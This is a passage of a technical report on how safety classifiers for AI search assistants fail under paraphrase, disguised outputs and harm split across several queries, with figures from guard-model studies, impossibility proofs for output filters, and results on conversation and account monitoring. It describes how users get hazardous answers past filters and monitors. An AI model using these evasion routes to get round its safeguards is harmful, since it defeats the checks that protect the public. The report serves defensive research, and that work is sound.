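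Review is more useful afterwards, when users appeal or when the operator wants to know which subjects cause the most false alarms. Appeals alone would give a distorted picture, because many users will rephrase the question or leave instead. Reviewing a random sample of flagged answers from each subject would be more informative. Reviewing a sample of answers that passed would show whether a looser rule for quotations had let usable methods through.

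## Hazardous material that has been reworded

A search assistant seldom copies its sources word for word. It shortens, merges and translates them, and puts technical prose into plain language. If a retrieved page contains a usable method for making sarin, the answer may give the same method in wording that doesn't appear on any web page. A content-only classifier has to recognise the method however it is worded, even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier.

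Some users try to get hazardous material past the classifier. They can ask for the answer in a disguised form or collect a method piece by piece over many conversations. Better training can in principle make a classifier consistent across ordinary rewordings, but one that reads a single answer at a time can't be guaranteed to catch material that has been disguised or split up.

### The same verdict for the same meaning

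Let A(y) be the set of all texts that mean the same as the answer y. A classifier g is invariant under paraphrase if

g(x, y) = g(x, y′)

for every question x, every answer y and every y′ in A(y).

A provenance-blind classifier can fail this condition, for example by passing a method written in the dry prose of an army manual and flagging the same method written in forum slang. Writing style tends to vary by source, so a classifier that reacts to style will in practice treat sources differently, even though it isn't given the source.

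The condition also depends on what counts as the same meaning. For a technical hazard, a reasonable test is whether a competent reader could carry out the same steps from either text. A summary that leaves out the quantities and temperatures doesn't meet this test, so the classifier can rightly allow it. Insults are harder to judge because a polite restatement keeps the claim but may be less harmful.

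### How often rewording changes the verdict

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models: Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma, each in two sizes. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset about hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers and paraphrased them. The same model then discarded any paraphrase it judged to have a different meaning.

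Each guard model scored every version from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be safe, and a score below 0.5 meant "unsafe". An answer counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite label. The table shows the share of answers that flipped, grouped by the score of the original wording.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
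|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move an answer across the threshold. The flips among confidently unsafe answers are more serious. Guard models often passed a reworded answer after classifying the original as unsafe with high confidence.

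Each answer had several chances to flip, so these figures don't mean that half of all rewordings escape. If each of ten independent paraphrases had a 6.7% chance of a flip, the flip rate would be 50%. A search assistant usually writes an answer once, so the rate per paraphrase is a better guide to ordinary use, but Pinneri and Louizos don't report it. The published flip rate is closer to the situation of a user who can keep asking for rewordings.

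The rates for unsafe answers also seem to come from few answers. When the researchers split the answers at 0.5 instead of into three groups, 59.09% of those that Llama Guard 3 8B rated unsafe flipped, which matches 13 out of 22. The rates for the other five models also match fractions with denominators below 60.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, when the judging model in its basic setting classified two sentences as equivalent, it was right 64% of the time. Accepting only its most confident classifications raised this to 92%, but identified only 6.5% of the true equivalents. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" was paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence forbids less than the first, so a guard model could reasonably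 treat them differently.

A set of paraphrases written and checked by people avoids this problem. It includes 19 paraphrases of a refusal, and Llama Guard 3 8B gave each an average safety score above 0.95. For 12 of them, however, the score differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9 with at least one user prompt. A polite refusal is about as harmless as an answer can be, so differences that large are clearly errors.

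### Training a guard model to agree with itself

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all versions of an answer similar scores. For n versions with safety scores p_1 to p_n, they chose a common target p̂ and minimised the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|.

The method needs no human labels and adjusts only a small set of added weights. The hard part is choosing p̂. A few high scores can pull up the mean, which is an obvious candidate.

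Their alternative takes account of the shape of the scores. It converts each score to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calculates Bowley's skewness from the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3 of the logits:

B = (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).

If B is clearly positive, the guard model scores a few versions as much safer than the rest, and the target is the 25th percentile. If B is clearly negative, it scores a few as much more dangerous, and the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, for example the 40th percentile.

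Suppose five versions of a harmful answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. The mean is 0.37 and the median is 0.15. B is about 0.8, so the skew-aware target is 0.12. Training then lowers the two high scores towards "unsafe".

The rule can also raise low scores. If the scores are 0.10, 0.40, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the target is 0.88, and training pushes the low scores up towards it. This is right if the answer is harmless. But if the answer is hazardous and the guard model detected the hazard in only two wordings, the model is trained to miss it in all five. Consistency training rewards agreement whether or not the majority of the scores is correct.

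On BeaverTails, a set of chat answers labelled by people, training towards the mean or median lowered accuracy by about 1%, and with some models no answers remained in the confidently unsafe group. Consistency alone doesn't show that a guard model works, because a model that passes everything is also consistent. Training towards the skew-aware target raised accuracy by an average of 2% to 3% in relative terms.

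### How much the training helped

The main result is that the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 44.5% to 24.7% after training. Across all six models, the average fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Pinneri and Louizos average the three confidence groups without weighting them by size, so the few ambiguous answers count as much as the many safe ones. The published group rates for the trained Llama Guard 3 8B average 27.8%, which doesn't match the reported 24.7%.

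Another of their experiments shows how misleading this average can be. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, which moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. It can't change any verdict at that threshold, yet it reduced ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1% by moving answers from one confidence group to another.

The rates at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are therefore more informative. The table shows these rates before and after training, along with accuracy on BeaverTails.

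| Guard model | Flips among answers rated unsafe | Flips among answers rated safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
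| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

Every model became more consistent on answers it rated unsafe, but five of the six became less consistent on answers they rated safe. Safe ratings are far more common in most products, so the total number of flips could rise. If the share of answers rated unsafe stayed the same, Llama Guard 3 8B would have fewer flips overall only if that share were above about 10%. An operator might still accept this trade-off because, when the original verdict is right, a flip from "unsafe" lets hazardous text through, while a flip from "safe" is a false alarm.

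Consistency is also of little use in a guard model that is often wrong. ShieldGemma misclassified more than half of the BeaverTails answers both before and after the training.

The researchers repeated the test with styles not used in training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips among confidently unsafe answers fell for all six models, including from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Flips among confidently safe answers rose for three models: from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for its 1B version, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B.

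Even before training, unfamiliar styles flipped 6% to 49% of the confidently safe answers, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Legal jargon matters more than pirate talk for a search assistant, because an assistant that summarises court judgments constantly moves between legal and everyday language.

### From hateful remarks to technical methods

All of these answers concern toxicity, so applying the results to weapons methods is an inference. A classifier for technical hazards can detect quantities, temperatures and named substances, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep, so its verdicts might be more stable under rewording. But one technical detail can decide whether a method works, and a guard model with little knowledge of chemistry may rely on familiar phrases instead of that detail.

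There is no known 2026 test of guard models on reworded retrieved passages. She et al. kept the answers fixed and changed the documents around them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had guard models judge answers based on retrieved documents, which is the relevant kind of text, but they compared guard models rather than wordings.

A suitable test would need many versions of one cited answer and a careful check that the hazard is the same in each. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) offers a useful procedure, although it uses it on harmful requests rather than cited answers. A rater decides whether each variant preserves the original's intent and separately scores the variant's explicitness from 1 to 10. For cited answers, people with technical knowledge would also have to confirm that each version still works.

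### Using paraphrases as a defence

Developers can also add paraphrases to the ordinary training data, giving each the label of the original text. Anthropic used this method, called augmentation, to train its constitutional classifiers on translated and paraphrased examples. Augmentation trains the classifier to give the right verdict, whereas consistency training only trains it to give the same verdict on a text and its paraphrases. However, augmentation needs correct labels, and a paraphrase that drops the crucial step will be mislabeled because it keeps the original's label.

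An operator who can't retrain a guard model could have another model paraphrase each finished answer several times, and withhold the answer if the guard model flags any version. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B rated 0.54% of its safe answers unsafe in at least one other wording, which suggests this rule would newly flag roughly that share. That is more than ten times the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's 2026 system refuses. Paraphrasing would also take time and computation, and the check would not suit an answer that the user is already reading.

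Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe only if at least two of their three guard models flagged it. If all three can detect a hazard, a rewording would have to get past two of them for the answer to count as safe. But the vote also discards any flag raised by only one model.

### What a disguise costs the model

A user who wants forbidden content can ask the model to express it in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. The model then has to solve the problem while keeping to that form, which makes its answers worse.

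In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two such attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half.

Both attacks also split up the request, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's loss of ability came from piecing the question together and how much came from disguising the answer. It also doesn't explain why one attack did so much more damage than the other. Some disguises are probably harder than others for the model to keep up while it works. Cunningham and colleagues find the variation worrying because it suggests that attackers can develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability. A more capable model might also lose less ability than Claude Opus 4 did.

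A drop in accuracy is still an obstacle for someone who can't check the answers. Plausible but wrong advice was one of the difficulties novices faced in the 2025 laboratory trial.

Ordinary rewording doesn't cause this loss of accuracy. Search assistants routinely summarise and rephrase, so a plain-language version of a dangerous page should be about as accurate as any other summary. An operator therefore can't rely on inaccuracy to limit the harm when a classifier misses a paraphrase.

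### What an output filter cannot guarantee

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved that no filter can reliably block every disguised answer by its meaning while still letting useful answers through. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the texts that the filter permits. The proof makes three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, so is any reversible transformation of it that the reader knows how to undo.
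- The model can apply any such transformation that the user asks for.
- The filter sees only the output and doesn't know which transformations the user can undo.

Under these assumptions, P must be either empty or the whole of Σⁿ, so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

Suppose the filter permits a text a and forbids a text b. Some reversible transformation turns b into a, and the user may know how to undo it. The filter can't distinguish a text that is just a from one that is b in disguise. The first assumption requires it to forbid a if it is b in disguise, and since it can't rule that out, it must always forbid a. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text.

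The result is correct, but it assumes an extremely strict standard, under which the filter must block any text that could be disguised hazardous material for some possible reader. A real classifier estimates what a text probably means, and a text that reads like a weather report is nearly always a weather report.

The second assumption also overestimates current models, as the losses on GPQA Diamond show. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they transform text, but expect code-running tools to remove many of them. An attacker must also find a transformation whose results look permissible, without knowing exactly what the filter permits.

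The third assumption excludes exchange classifiers, because the user normally has to describe the transformation somewhere in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues say the strict result doesn't apply to systems that consider inputs and outputs together. This fits the lower rate of successful attacks that Cunningham and colleagues found for their exchange classifier. The proof also doesn't cover methods that read a model's internal activations, such as probes.

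The proof also does not rule out a classifier that is perfectly consistent across ordinary paraphrases. Anyone can understand a paraphrase without a key, so the classifier has the same information as the reader. The student's question about the Tokyo attack involves no secret transformation, and if the classifier missed a hazard in the answer, that would be an ordinary error that training might correct.

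Programs raise a separate problem, because Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is of a given kind, such as harmful. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection as evidence that the task is hard in practice too. A classifier faces the same difficulty when a search assistant quotes code from a vulnerability notice.

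*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) extends the argument to filters that see both the prompt and the answer. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long computation to open. If such puzzles exist, then for every language model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell apart from the original model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

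The second model and its measure of harm are both special constructions. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, so their result matters most for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated business plan, and less for a sarin method that a chemist would recognise. They also conclude more broadly that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which is right if it means that filters can't guarantee safety. In Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming programme, no reported attack got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, which shows that a filter can make misuse much harder without guaranteeing safety.

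### Harm spread over several answers

A classifier can judge every answer correctly and still miss a harmful project. Glukhov and colleagues describe a forbidden text w as a set of parts e_1 to e_n combined by a structure S:

w = S(e_1, e_2, …, e_n).

Each part may be harmless and have many innocent uses. If the user collects the parts in separate conversations, a classifier that checks one answer at a time never receives S. The user has to know or learn S, and has to know which parts to ask for. This limits the danger, since a person who could assemble everything without help would gain little from the parts.

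In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a person can gain by asking a model for a hazardous answer in parts. They produced 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models answered wrongly, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without such restrictions could answer. A weak model broke each question into parts, put these to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer.

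GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly. When the questions were divided into parts, the weak model reached 45.3%, or 50.6% after training in how to divide them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the corresponding figures were 3.0%, 41.6% and 46.0%. The direct scores are below chance because refusals count as wrong, so the gain over guessing is smaller than the rise in scores. The answers counted as correct were those on which three language models agreed, and no experts confirmed them.

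People may spread their questions out without meaning to evade anything. Brown and colleagues cite the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had reportedly asked ChatGPT several separate questions, none of them directly about how to build a bomb.

The parts are hard to recognise one at a time. Brown and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUC of 0.60 on the separate queries and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was difficult because the harmless queries were parts of related questions that models normally answer. It covered only queries, so applying the results to answers is an inference.

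A classifier can judge a deep-research agent's output as a whole because the agent puts the parts into one report, but it has no such report to judge when a user asks a search assistant for ten short answers.

### Reviewing conversations and accounts

If a user splits a harmful task into parts within one conversation, the operator can give the classifier the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on synthetic records of AI agents, including 582 in which a user split up a harmful task. A monitor given only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one given the whole conversation so far had an AUC of 0.96. When at most 10% of harmless records could be flagged, the first caught 78% of harmful records and the second caught 96%.

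A limit of 10% is far too high for a public search assistant, and the monitors often flagged conversations at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the interval from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor given the whole conversation placed its first flag within that interval in only 17% of cases, and the best monitor did so in 50%. Most of the other first flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Many of the monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request as soon as it arose.

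A monitor's instructions mattered as much as the amount of text it saw. The monitor that saw the whole conversation had to judge whether the tasks together revealed a harmful intent. When a malicious instruction came from a tool's output rather than from the tasks, this monitor's AUC was 0.52, barely better than chance. Another monitor saw the same text but judged the agent's current action, and its AUC was 0.985. This suggests that a monitor for a search assistant should judge what the assistant writes, because a page may be malicious even when the user is innocent. The same Gemma model wrote all the agent messages and simulated tool outputs, and none of the records specifically tests answers with citations.

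Detecting harm spread over separate conversations requires a record for each user. Brown and colleagues first reviewed each user's latest queries, but this failed when harmless queries displaced the suspicious ones. They then kept the 30 most suspicious queries from a history of up to 400 and had a second model look for a pattern. The AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users when the second model was Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when it was the specially trained Llama Guard 3 8B. A large number of harmless queries still raised the false-positive rate considerably.

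This kind of review assumes that the operator can link all of a user's queries, but people can open new accounts, and some search assistants don't require an account. The operator also has to store the most suspicious-looking queries, which may be the ones users least want kept. A toxicologist's query history could look alarming for years without containing anything improper.

Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring as well as filters. A company could let verified researchers see technical detail that it withholds from anonymous users. The content classifier would still give the same text the same score, and the company would decide separately who may read it.
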